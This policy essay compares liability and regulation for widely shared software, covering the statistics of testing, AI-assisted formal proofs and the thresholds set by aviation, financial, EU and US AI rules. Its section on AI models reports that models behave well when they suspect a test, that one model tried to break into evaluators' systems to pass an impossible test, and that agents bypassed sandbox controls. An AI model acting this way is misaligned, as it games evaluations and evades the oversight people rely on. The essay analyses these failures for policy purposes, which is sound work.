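Of the five cases, Toyota best supports liability. A rich company paid for harm that mostly came one crash at a time, and many of the victims had physical injuries that courts readily compensate. Failures of shared software rarely have these features. NotPetya shows most clearly why damages can't be relied on, because no change in the law could have made Intellect Service pay $10 billion. CrowdStrike is more ambiguous, since supporters of regulation can point to how little the company has paid, but Weil could reply that courts have never applied the kind of liability he recommends.

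These cases cannot show how well liability deters, because all five are failures. Suppose that 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a disaster every year, and that liability cuts this to half a per cent. There would be five disasters a year on average instead of ten. Anyone who studied only the disasters that happened would miss the five that liability had prevented. The same objection applies to using the Boeing 737 MAX to show that certification fails.

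The largest cases also take years to resolve. Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) gives early estimates of insured losses from the 12 to 14 November 2026 failure of Microsoft 365, a widely used set of office programs. If the legal disputes take as long as those over CrowdStrike's outage, courts will still be deciding in 2028 who should pay.

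### Evidence from larger samples

Better evidence comes from comparing many firms before and after a change in what they stand to lose. Boomhower, whose work on drilling companies Trout cites, studied a Texas law that required oil and gas producers to buy bonds to cover environmental damage. About 6 per cent of producers, mostly small firms with poor environmental records, soon left the market. Groundwater contamination and other environmental problems declined sharply. This supports Trout's case for compulsory insurance, at least where the harm is small enough to insure.

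The effect of liability on larger firms is less clear. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that higher liability costs generally went with more spending on product research among American manufacturers, but that spending fell where those costs were very high. Product research includes much besides safety, so this is only indirect evidence about precautions.

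The evidence from medicine is more direct, but it conflicts. Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after American states capped malpractice damages. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found that doctors in military hospitals gave active-duty patients, who could not sue, about 5 per cent less treatment than patients who could, with no measurable harm to their health. In both studies, liability seems to change what doctors do, though some of the extra care in the second may have been wasted.

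None of this research measures how much software makers spend on testing. The closest is a study by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) of state laws that made companies tell people when their data had been stolen. The laws reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6 per cent on average, but they worked partly by warning the victims, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of damages.

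Software makers also sell the same product everywhere, which makes the effect of liability on them hard to study. A state that abolished the economic loss rule could not expect safer software than its neighbours, because every customer would receive the same code. The European Union's new directive has a similar drawback, but it does not cover businesses' losses. Once it applies, researchers could compare how makers of consumer and business software change their testing, if those companies disclosed their budgets.

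## Whether testing can rule out rare failures

A regulator that could see every company's testing budget would still have to judge what the tests had shown. The invented software company from earlier sections cuts its yearly chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent by spending $46 million on testing. An inspector could easily check that the company had spent the money, but would find it much harder to check that the software now fails only once in 10,000 years on average.

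### What a clean record shows

Suppose a program fails at an average rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is

e^(−λn).

A long run without failure would be very unlikely if λ were high, so a clean record is evidence that λ is low. Testers usually rule out any rate that would have given them less than a 5 per cent chance of the clean record they saw. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

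e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, testers who run a program for 3,000 hours without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once per 1,000 hours. For the most critical aircraft systems, the target is less than one failure per billion hours. Showing that takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000. A single failure would raise the total to 4.7 billion hours.

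In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 10 billion hours to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that testers can rarely run more than ten copies at once because such systems are so expensive.

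Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the remaining faults are rarer and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one would take more than 300,000 years to appear.

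Engineers can also have several teams write the same program separately and use the answer most versions give. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that versions almost never fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

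Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what testers should believe if they start out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another year. To put the chance of failure on the next ten-hour flight at one in a billion, testers would need about 10 billion hours of running without failure, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's. Littlewood and Strigini found that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helps, but not nearly enough to make up the shortfall.

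Testing can still support less demanding claims. An emergency shutdown system might be needed only once a year, and engineers can simulate emergencies much faster than they occur. Showing that the system fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies takes 30,000 successful simulations, or about three weeks if each lasts a minute. Butler and Finelli make an exception for such slow systems, but not for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

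Aviation authorities examine how manufacturers develop software instead of asking for a measured failure rate. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, quotes a British regulator who accepted that nobody could fully verify the software of the Airbus A320. Butler and Finelli had expected software disasters to become more frequent unless methods changed, but airliners have built up a good safety record, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of their paper. Most of that evidence came from flights carrying passengers, however, and even 300 million hours of flight without a software disaster would show only that the rate was below one in 100 million hours.

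### What self-driving cars added

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car needs

3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it is no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not settle the question before the cars went on sale.

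Companies have since gathered much of the missing evidence by introducing cars gradually and counting injuries, which are far more common than deaths. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported on 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. They found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers on the same roads. Waymo had driven only a fifth of the distance that Kalra and Paddock said was needed to assess the death rate, but a car that rarely injures people probably also kills fewer.

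This works because minor and fatal crashes often have similar causes. It would work less well for a simultaneous failure of shared software, which may have nothing in common with the small faults that customers regularly report. A good record also applies only to the version of the software that produced it, so Waymo's miles provide little evidence of what a faulty update could do to the whole fleet at once.

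Testers can also use their knowledge of how a program works. Suppose a fault appears only when three unusual conditions coincide, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Random tests would find it about once in a billion attempts, but an engineer who can create each condition separately might need only a few thousand. Theorem, which develops verification tools, similarly claims in *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* that the effort its method requires grows only with the logarithm of a bug's rarity, so a bug a thousand times rarer takes a fixed amount of extra work instead of a thousand times as much. This depends on dividing the program in the right places, and Butler and Finelli's limits still apply to anyone who must test the program as a whole.

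None of these calculations accounts for attackers. The rule of three assumes that test inputs resemble those in ordinary use, but an attacker searches for inputs that ordinary use would never produce.

### What a staged rollout catches

A staged rollout is a test on real customers, and it is very good at finding faults that affect many machines. If a fault crashes a fraction f of machines and the first stage has m machines, the chance of at least one crash is

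1 − e^(−fm).

If a fault crashes a fraction f of machines, the chance of at least one crash in a first stage of m machines reaches 95 per cent when m = 3/f, again by the rule of three. A first stage of 85,000 computers, 1 per cent of the number that crashed in July 2024, would probably produce at least one crash from any fault that affects more than 1 machine in 28,000.

| Fault in an update | Chance that one test computer crashes | Crashes in a 1 per cent stage | Crashes if everyone has the update |
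|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes every machine | 100% | 85,000 | 8.5 million |
| Crashes 1 machine in 1,000 | 0.1% | About 85 | 8,500 |
| Crashes 1 machine in 1 million | 0.0001% | Probably none | 8 or 9 |
| Crashes every machine on a date next month | None | None | 8.5 million |

CrowdStrike's fault belongs in the first row, so either check would have caught it. Both checks cost so little that a rule requiring them hardly needs a cost-benefit study.

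The crashes are harder to notice when a fault affects few machines. Suppose 1 computer in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons. About 85 computers in the first stage would then crash anyway, and that number would vary by about 9 from day to day. The company would need roughly 28 extra crashes to be confident something was wrong, so it would usually notice only faults that affect at least 1 machine in 3,000. If it tried the update only on office computers, it would also miss a fault specific to hospital equipment.

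A fault that appears only on a certain date or after a certain running time will pass every earlier stage of testing, however many machines take part. Running 8.5 million computers for an hour adds up to 970 years of operation but covers only one hour of calendar time. In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its electrical power if it stayed switched on for 248 days. A counter in the generators' control software would overflow, and if all four control units had started together, they would shut down together. The spare units and thousands of shorter test flights would not have revealed this fault, but a laboratory test that ran for long enough did.

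Testing can also miss faults that only rare inputs trigger. CrowdStrike's faulty code passed its staged release in early 2024 because no rule file yet put a specific condition in the 21st field. A rule on staged rollouts therefore has to cover data files and settings as well as code, since a change to any of them can trigger an existing fault.

Some faults never cause a crash. A security program that fails to recognise an intruder keeps running normally, and so does a payroll program that pays the wrong amount. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such errors rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for, because the program has broken only an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic tried four ways of using AI models to find these errors, and the simplest worked best. AI may therefore make a careful search much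 cheaper, but a search that finds nothing still doesn't prove that the program is free of such errors.

### What a formal proof covers

The rule of three does not apply to formal verification, which does not rely on a sample. A proof that CrowdStrike's program never reads beyond the end of a list would hold for every possible rule file, including files nobody thought to test. A small program called a proof checker examines every step of the proof, so readers can trust even a long one by an unreliable author.

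Until recently, proving software correct cost too much for most programs. The standard example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code and a proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. If a person-year costs $200,000, the proof cost $4 million, or about $460 per line. At that rate, a proof for a program of a million lines would cost $460 million, ten times the invented company's best testing budget.

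AI has changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are components that other programs use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project, a collaboration with Theorem, took a few weeks.

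The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program enormous numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem compiled each test together with its library and added checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Their software then generated the claim that the resulting program would not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the checker accepted or rejected it. When Claude found a bug, it fixed the library and proved the claim for the new version. It found hundreds of bugs, and random testing would be unlikely to find some of them because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

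The comparison with seL4 makes the new method look somewhat better than it is, because not crashing is a much weaker property than doing exactly what a full specification requires. But Claude has proved stronger properties too. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, it proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows its published standard.

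### What a specification can leave out

A proof covers only the claim that somebody chose to prove. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that lets other programs read a file in pieces. Its fuzz test opens a file, reads from it once and closes it, and a proof could correctly establish that this sequence never crashes. But suppose another program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte file and then asks for 40 more. Only 24 bytes are left, but the library copies 40, including 16 from beyond the end of the file. The proof misses this error because the fuzz test never reaches the faulty case. CrowdStrike's tests missed the same kind of error for the same reason.

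Lim and colleagues therefore want to prove claims that hold for every permitted way of using a library. They have published suitable claims for 29 libraries and invited others to prove them. These proofs are harder because they have to cover sequences of calls of any length. They argue that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it.

The claim may also rest on a false assumption. If CrowdStrike's engineers had proved that their program was safe whenever it received the 21 fields in the definition, the proof would have been valid, but the computers would still have crashed because the program received only 20. The October 2026 proofs reduce this risk because they are about the compiled program, not a description of it. They still assume that the models of the processor and Linux are accurate, and they apply only to programs that do one thing at a time.

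AI can make these mistakes as well as help to avoid them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI that had to translate a deliberately false step into formal mathematics. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 45, but the step gave 51. The AI assumed without comment that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption made any conclusion provable, including the false step. In another test the paper cites, the computer accepted 89.5 per cent of an AI's formal statements as valid, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services and has an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the examples are easy to check.

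This gap has affected real products. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes a formally verified encryption library that gave wrong results because of a bug in an internal component it depended on. The article criticises the library's maker, Cryspen, for publicising the bug poorly. A week later, Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) announced that Cryspen was rewriting its documentation to state more precisely what it had verified and what it assumed.

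### What cheaper proofs let a regulator ask for

A proof requirement makes sense when the proof costs less than the harm it prevents. Suppose a memory error in a shared component has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 million of harm. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. If a proof that ruled out such errors cost $4 million, it would take eight years to pay for itself, and engineers would probably have changed the component by then. If AI cut the cost to $50,000, the proof would pay for itself in about five weeks, and a company could no longer refuse on the grounds that the cost was out of proportion to the benefit.

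Proofs that are easy to produce also weaken the objection that officials know too little to judge a company's software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that an AI's tendency to make things up hardly matters, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. A regulator could run the checker itself without having to trust the company or its AI. Officials would still need experts to read the claim being proved and its assumptions, but these are usually far shorter than the program or the proof.

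Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, suggests dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and naming the verified properties instead. A regulation following that advice might require makers of widely used security software to prove that no data file can crash the part that reads such files, to publish their assumptions, and to repeat the proof whenever the code changes. For a product like CrowdStrike's, one such proof would cover every future rule file, so the requirement would not delay frequent updates to those files.

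Such a rule would be premature for CrowdStrike's own program, because it runs in the Windows kernel, where many tasks happen at once, and the October 2026 method does not yet cover programs like that. For simpler shared components, the case for the rule is already strong. The project needed no work from the volunteers who maintain the libraries, which partly answers the complaint that they could never meet a heavy testing duty. A public fund could pay for the proofs.

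Some software will remain impossible to prove correct, however easy proofs become to produce. Keles compares a program to a car, in which the engine has a clear job but no formula defines a good seat. Engineers can prove useful things about a database, but much less about whether a hospital's screens will lead a tired nurse to choose the wrong dose.

### Why AI models are harder to test

AI models have the same problem in an extreme form. A specification can completely describe a compression program because every input has a correct output. But the right response to a question about poisons depends on who is asking and what they will do next, and a chemistry student may use the same words as a murderer. Engineers could prove that a filter blocks a particular phrase, but no list of such properties guarantees safe behaviour.

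Developers therefore have to rely mainly on tests. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 test conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures in 10,000. A model that has a billion conversations a day could stay within that limit and still fail 300,000 times a day. Tests of this kind can reveal common failures, but not a catastrophe that would happen once in a billion conversations.

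Even the limit of 3 in 10,000 assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found this assumption increasingly doubtful. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models often consider whether they are in a test, and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is little evidence of how it would behave otherwise.

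The rule of three can show how much this matters. Let s be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test and behaves well only for that reason. Let d be the chance that testers notice bad behaviour when it occurs. If they see none in n tests, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes

3 / (n × (1 − s) × d).

If the model never suspects that it is being tested and testers notice every failure, the upper limit on its failure rate after 10,000 tests is 0.03 per cent. If it suspects nine tests in ten and testers notice half of its failures, the limit is twenty times as high, at 0.6 per cent. If it suspects every test, the tests set no limit.

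Nobody knows s for a real model. A model can suspect that it is being tested without mentioning this in the reasoning text that testers read, and suspicion does not always change its behaviour. Excluding every test in which the model mentions suspicion would not solve the problem, because the remaining tests may be those that gave it the least opportunity to do harm.

AISI's evaluations provide more direct evidence on d. AISI used an automatic monitor to look for models that cheated, and it treats its count as a minimum because the monitor may have missed some. In one case, a model faced a cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but a model that will attempt a break-in to pass a test could also get a good score it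 does not deserve.

Developers can keep monitoring a model after release, often by having another AI review its actions and reasoning text. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. A regulator that accepted weak tests before release because it expected monitoring to catch the remaining failures would be relying on a safeguard that is becoming less dependable.

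Tests are still worth requiring, because a failed test is much more informative than a passed one. One test in which a model helps to build a weapon would justify delaying its release, even if 10,000 passed tests would not show that it was safe.

Proofs may be more useful for the software around a model than for the model itself. The controls that OpenAI's agents bypassed in July 2026 were ordinary software. Engineers could try to prove that no program running inside such controls can open an outside connection, and a developer could require such a proof before running its most dangerous tests. The proof would help much less after release, when customers want agents that can use the internet.

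## How to measure exposure and where to set the thresholds

A regulator that wants to require proofs, staged rollouts or independent tests must decide which makers the rules should cover. Nobody can directly observe a product's societal exposure before it fails, so existing laws rely on substitutes that officials can check: how bad one failure could be, a firm's share of a market, the type of product, an industry's dependence on a supplier, and the size of an AI model or its developer.

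### How bad one failure could be

Aviation authorities sort failures by severity. In large aircraft, a "major" failure significantly reduces safety margins, a "hazardous" one could seriously injure or kill a few people, and a "catastrophic" one could kill many and normally destroys the aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) limits each possible major failure to about one in 100,000 flight hours, each hazardous failure to about one in 10 million, and each catastrophic failure to about one in a billion. In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

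The billion comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Engineers assumed that an aircraft had a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total:

(1 / 10 million) / 100 = 1 / 1 billion.

Testing cannot confirm that software fails this rarely. When a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA lets the manufacturer show instead that it developed the system with rigour proportionate to the harm a failure could cause.

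For software, the usual way to show this is to follow DO-178C, a standard with five levels that the American body RTCA published in 2011. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them. Level D, for minor failures, has 26 objectives, and level E has none. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's outcome. DO-178C assigns no failure probability to any level, so an engineer cannot assume that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

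DO-178C also covers data files that change how a program behaves, and assigns them the same level as the program that reads them. CrowdStrike tested its rule files less strictly than its code, which this approach would not have allowed.

The aviation limits apply to each hour that one aircraft flies, so they do not tighten as the fleet grows. That suits failures that affect one aircraft at a time. For shared software, a rate of one failure per billion hours could mean two very different things. On 8.5 million computers that run all day, one independent failure per billion machine-hours would crash about 74 computers a year, while one simultaneous failure per billion hours would crash all of them about once in 114,000 years.

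Severity ratings also depend on the manufacturer's judgement. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX as "major" rather than "catastrophic". The lower rating allowed a frequency 10,000 times higher and avoided the ban on catastrophic failures caused by a single fault.

Hilary Allen, a law professor, would apply aviation's approach to software that runs critical financial systems. In The Regulatory Review's *How Regulators Should Supervise Software*, Allen argues that financial losses can be severe enough to cause physical harm, so this software should meet much stricter standards than a social media app. But Allen adds that many agencies lack the engineers to check whether a firm's code does what the firm claims.

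### Share of a market

The SEC's Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) covers the computer systems behind American stock trading. Stock exchanges of any size must comply, but a private trading venue must comply only if it meets the thresholds in eCFR's *§ 242.1000 Definitions*, the online text of the rule. For listed shares, the venue must handle either at least 1 per cent of all trading by value, or at least 0.25 per cent of all trading and at least 5 per cent of the trading in a single share. It must reach one of these thresholds in at least four of the previous six months, and it has another six months to prepare the first time it does.

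Firms under the rule need backup systems and plans to restart their most critical systems within two hours of a widespread disruption. They must report serious problems to the SEC. Every year, "objective personnel", who may be the firm's own staff, must review its risks, security and software development.

Trading volume is easy to measure and changes in it appear every month. But it measures the venue, not the company that wrote its software. TechTarget's *Regulation SCI* explains that a regulated firm must check an outside supplier and reconsider using it if the firm cannot manage the relationship. Suppose one supplier runs the systems of 20 private venues, each with 0.9 per cent of all trading and less than 5 per cent in any one share. A fault could stop 18 per cent of all trading, but none of the venues would have to comply with the regulation.

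The rule does not cover ordinary brokers either, so it would not have applied to the order system that ruined Knight Capital. In 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The type of product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to most software and connected devices sold in the EU and sorts them by their main function. Makers of products in the default class check their own compliance. "Important" products fall into two classes. Makers of Class I products, such as browsers, password managers, operating systems and software that removes malware, may check their own compliance only if they fully follow recognised standards or hold a suitable certificate. Class II products, such as firewalls and systems that detect intrusions, always need an outside assessment.

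The "critical" class contains only a few kinds of hardware, such as smartcards and the gateways that connect smart meters. The European Commission may require an official security certificate for them. Until it does, their makers have the same choices as makers of class II products.

A product category can be classed as important if it could disrupt "a large number of other products", but the Act doesn't specify how many. A password manager with 500 users belongs to the same class as one with 50 million. The advantage is that a maker knows its duties before it sells any copies and cannot escape them by staying small, but those duties also don't increase as more people use the product.

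The Act mainly concerns attackers, but some of its requirements would have been relevant to the July 2024 outage. Makers must test their products regularly, limit the harm those products do to services on other devices and, where applicable, let users postpone automatic security updates. The Act does not require staged rollouts. Makers must distribute security updates "without delay", which probably allows short stages, but a maker in a hurry could cite the phrase as a reason to skip them.

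### How far an industry depends on a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) measures dependence from the customer's side. Banks, insurers and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three financial supervisors used those registers to identify critical suppliers. They considered four things:

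- how much a large failure would disrupt the financial system
- how important the supplier's customers are
- whether those customers rely on it for critical functions
- how easily they could replace it

HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA* counts 19 companies on the first list of critical providers, published in November 2025. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* notes that DORA defines technology suppliers very broadly, but that only critical ones face EU-level oversight. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. They can impose daily penalties on a company for refusing to cooperate with an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the company.

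Britain's test has no numerical threshold. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party if it thinks a failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how many financial firms the supplier serves and how much essential activities depend on its services. HM Treasury (2024) expected to designate only a small number of suppliers. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that there were nine by 17 November 2026. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

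The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* explains that the Bank and two other regulators can make binding rules for these suppliers and take action against those that break them. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* lists duties that include rehearsing failures, reporting incidents in stages and assessing their own compliance. The regulators can also order a review by outside experts. They oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, not a supplier's other products.

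Contract registers come closer to measuring exposure than any sales count, but they can miss suppliers further down the chain. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that some companies missing from the EU's list may meet the criteria, and points to an outage on the day the list was published. The outage was at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites and, like CrowdStrike, was not on the list. Cloudflare had sent a data file across its network that was too large for its software to handle, a fault very similar to CrowdStrike's.

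### Computing power, users and revenue

Laws on frontier AI mostly start from the number of calculations a developer used to train a model. Engineers estimate this as

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that the developer adjusts in training, and tokens are the pieces of text in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

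That is above the threshold in the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based partly on its abilities and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. This test is closer to a direct count of exposed customers than any in the other laws compared here.

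The same model would fall below California's SB 53 threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above that threshold must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, but the final version adopted California's revenue threshold.

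The great advantage of computing power is that developers can calculate it before anybody uses the model. It would therefore have covered van der Merwe and colleagues' hypothetical case of a worm that escaped when the model had no customers. But it measures ability only indirectly. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. It also covers more models of ordinary ability as computing gets cheaper.

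Revenue is a worse guide to risk. It shows which firms can afford to comply, but a revenue threshold exempts the poorest firms from the heavier duties, and Shavell's model implies that damages deter those firms least. The fines may also be too small to deter the firms the threshold covers. California's fines are at most $1 million per violation, while the invented software company in earlier sections saved about $23 million a year by testing too little.

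The table compares the eight regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Who checks | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation rules and DO-178C | Worst effect of a failure on an aircraft | Safety analysis and more rigorous development as severity rises | FAA and manufacturers' authorised representatives | In force |
| Regulation SCI | 1% of share trading, or 0.25% plus 5% in one share; all exchanges | Backups, recovery plans, incident reports, yearly review | The firm's reviewers and the SEC | In force |
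| Cyber Resilience Act | Main function of the product | Secure design, testing, updates, incident reports | The maker or an outside body, depending on class; national authorities | Incident reports since September 2026, other duties from December 2027 |
| DORA | Four criteria for financial firms' dependence | Cooperation with inspections and a response to recommendations | EU financial supervisors | 19 suppliers on the first list |
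| UK critical third parties | Threat to financial stability or confidence | Risk management, rehearsals, incident reports | Bank of England and two other regulators | Nine suppliers |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations or a Commission decision | Model tests, risk reduction, security, incident reports | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties | Published safety plan, model information, incident reports | State emergency office receives reports; Attorney General enforces | In force since January 2026 |
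| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator; Attorney General enforces | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### One security tool under every rule

Suppose a mid-sized firm with $300 million in revenue sells a security tool in Europe and the United States. The tool runs in the Windows kernel on 8.5 million machines, all in hospitals and airlines, and receives new rule files several times a day. It includes a small AI model trained with 10^21 operations. A bad file could crash as many computers as CrowdStrike's did in July 2024, and more of them would be in hospitals.

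| Rule | Does it apply to the tool? | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation rules and DO-178C | No, because the tool runs in airline offices and airports, not on aircraft | Nothing |
| Regulation SCI | No, because no trading venue uses it | Nothing |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, as an important product | Incident reports now; secure design, testing and possibly an outside assessment from December 2027 |
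| DORA and UK critical third parties | No, because its customers are not financial firms | Nothing |
| EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules | No, because its model is small and has a narrow purpose | Nothing |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, because its model used 100,000 times too little computing power | Nothing |

None of the American rules applies. In Europe, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the tool because it is security software, and would still cover it if it ran on only 850 machines.

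The Act's reporting duty already applies. A crash that stopped hospital computers would probably count as a severe incident, because the definition includes damage to the product's ability to protect important functions and does not require an attacker. The firm would have to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more details within 72 hours and submit a final report within a month of sending those details. These reports would help other makers avoid the same fault, but would not prevent the first crash.

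From December 2027, the firm's duties will depend on whether the tool's main function is to remove malware (class I) or to detect intrusions (class II). Like most modern security software, the tool does both. The European Union (2025) has adopted technical descriptions of each category to help settle such cases. The classification matters because a class I maker that follows recognised standards can avoid an outside assessment. Even in class II, the assessor would examine the design and the process for handling security flaws, but not each rule file.

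The European Union could go further without a new law. The Commission may add a category to the critical list if essential organisations depend heavily on it, or if incidents could seriously disrupt supply chains. Security tools used across hospitals and airlines could well qualify. The Commission could then require a certificate, if a suitable scheme existed. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would extend the idea of critical suppliers to health and transport, which makes it a better fit for this tool than the financial rules.

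### Small components and unpaid maintainers

All of these measures tend to miss small components inside other products. Log4j, a free program that records what other software is doing, had no revenue, and few people outside the field had heard of it. When researchers announced a serious flaw in it in December 2021, Google's engineers found that more than 35,000 packages of Java code were affected. Over 80 per cent of those packages used Log4j only indirectly, through one or more other components.

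The Cyber Resilience Act offers a way to find such components. Makers must list the parts of their software, and authorities may collect the lists for a whole category of products to assess how far the EU depends on particular components. But the lists only have to include parts that the maker uses directly, and such a list would have left out Log4j in most of the packages Google examined. Requiring complete lists would be an easy improvement, since software can usually generate them automatically.

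Once a component is found to be critical, someone must still decide who should pay to check it. The Act exempts volunteers who do not make money from their software. Foundations and companies that support open-source projects over a long period have lighter duties, such as adopting a security policy and cooperating with authorities, but individual maintainers do not count as such supporters. In March 2024 an engineer found a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool in many versions of Linux. Whoever hid it had spent two years gaining the trust of the tool's overworked volunteer maintainer, on whom the Act would have placed no duty.

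The duty falls instead on companies that put free components in their products. They must check the components carefully, report any flaws to the maintainers and share their repairs. This is fair, because these companies earn the money, but it could waste much effort. If 10,000 companies each spent $1,000 checking the same library, they would spend $10 million, 200 times the $50,000 that a single proof might cost. The Act lets the Commission set up voluntary programmes to certify open-source software, which would allow companies to share one good check.

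A project can also lose the exemption by charging more for technical support than it costs to provide, because the project may then count as commercial. Only recovering that cost does not make it commercial. A volunteer who turned a popular library into a modest business could have to meet a manufacturer's duties, so some maintainers may refuse money that would let them spend more time on security.

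### Exposure that grows after release

A check before release relies on the initial number of customers, which is usually small. Regulation SCI addresses this by measuring trading every month, but it reacts slowly. A venue that passed the threshold every month from January would meet the four-month test at the end of April but would not have to comply until the end of October.

Designation can be slow. Britain's regulators published their rules for critical third parties in November 2024, and the first designations took effect 20 months later, in July 2026. A product whose users doubled every six months would have about ten times as many users by then. Adding a supplier to an existing regime is faster than setting up a new one, but every designation requires consultation and gives the supplier time to object.

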